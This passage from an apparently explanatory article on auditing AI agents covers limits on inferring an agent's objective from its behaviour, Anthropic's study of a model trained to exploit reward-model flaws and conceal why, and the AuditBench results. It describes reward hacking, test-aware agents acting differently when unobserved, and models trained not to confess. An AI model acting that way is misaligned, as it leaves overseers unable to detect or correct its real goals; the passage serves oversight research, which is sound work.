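and the largest is 0.8, so the auditor cannot rule out either treatment. If 80 percent of patients had had this blood pressure from the start, the smallest advantage would be 0.8 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, and the auditor could rule out B.

Bellot and colleagues prove that evidence from several environments narrows these limits, and that the auditor cannot rule out any action if the agent knows the environment has changed but the nature of the change is completely unspecified. The formula also shows why test-aware agents are so hard to predict. If we replace the blood pressure with a sign that the agent is not under test, and that sign never appears in the log, both probabilities are zero and the smallest advantage is −1, the lowest possible value.

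These limits assume that the auditor knows what the agent is maximising, but an audit for reward hacking is needed because this is in doubt. Bellot and colleagues therefore consider a system that pursues a different notion of health from the measured one. If the two agree on at least 90 percent of the measured recoveries, the smallest advantage of A is 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64. This version of the limit cannot exceed zero, however common the blood pressure is. It therefore cannot rule out any action if the auditor knows only that the agent's real objective usually agrees with the measured one on good outcomes.

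### Audits of models with a planted objective

Auditors can sometimes use evidence other than behaviour, and researchers can measure how much it helps by planting an objective in a model and asking others to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Anthropic, 2025) used this method. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and not to admit why. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models score highly. A reward function fitted only to the model's recipes would have assigned a value to chocolate but would not have predicted the other behaviours.

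Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three teams with access to the training data found the objective and identified the flaws, while the fourth, which lacked that access, failed.

The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviours and looked at which features became active. Anthropic later found that searching the training data for text similar to that sentence worked just as well, so the autoencoder had not necessarily revealed anything hidden in the model. The autoencoder was more useful in another test, where features related to flaws in reward models were active while the model was adding chocolate to a recipe. Switching these features on and off changed whether it added chocolate. A text search based on the recipe found only other recipes.

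Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams, and notes that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains everything. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited the models without access to their training data. It had ten guesses per model and succeeded if any of them was right.

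| Tools available to the auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and a steering method meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation and many automatically written prompts for the model to answer as a user | 53.2% |
| Conversation and many automatically written passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Tools that examined the models' internals helped less than the best tools that only prompted them, and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit. Results also depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. With the best tool, the auditor succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models that had learned from documents describing the behaviour, as Anthropic's had. The tool helped much less on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all on those that had also been trained not to confess by the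 stronger of two methods. Learning from examples is closer to how a model would pick up reward hacking, so the lower success rates are probably the better guide to how well such audits would detect it.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the audit, because the agent used the tool too little, could not separate the evidence from noise, or failed to draw the right hypothesis from it. Stronger agents may overcome some of these problems. Every model in the benchmark has a hidden behavior, so the success rates do not measure how often an auditor would report one in a model that has none.
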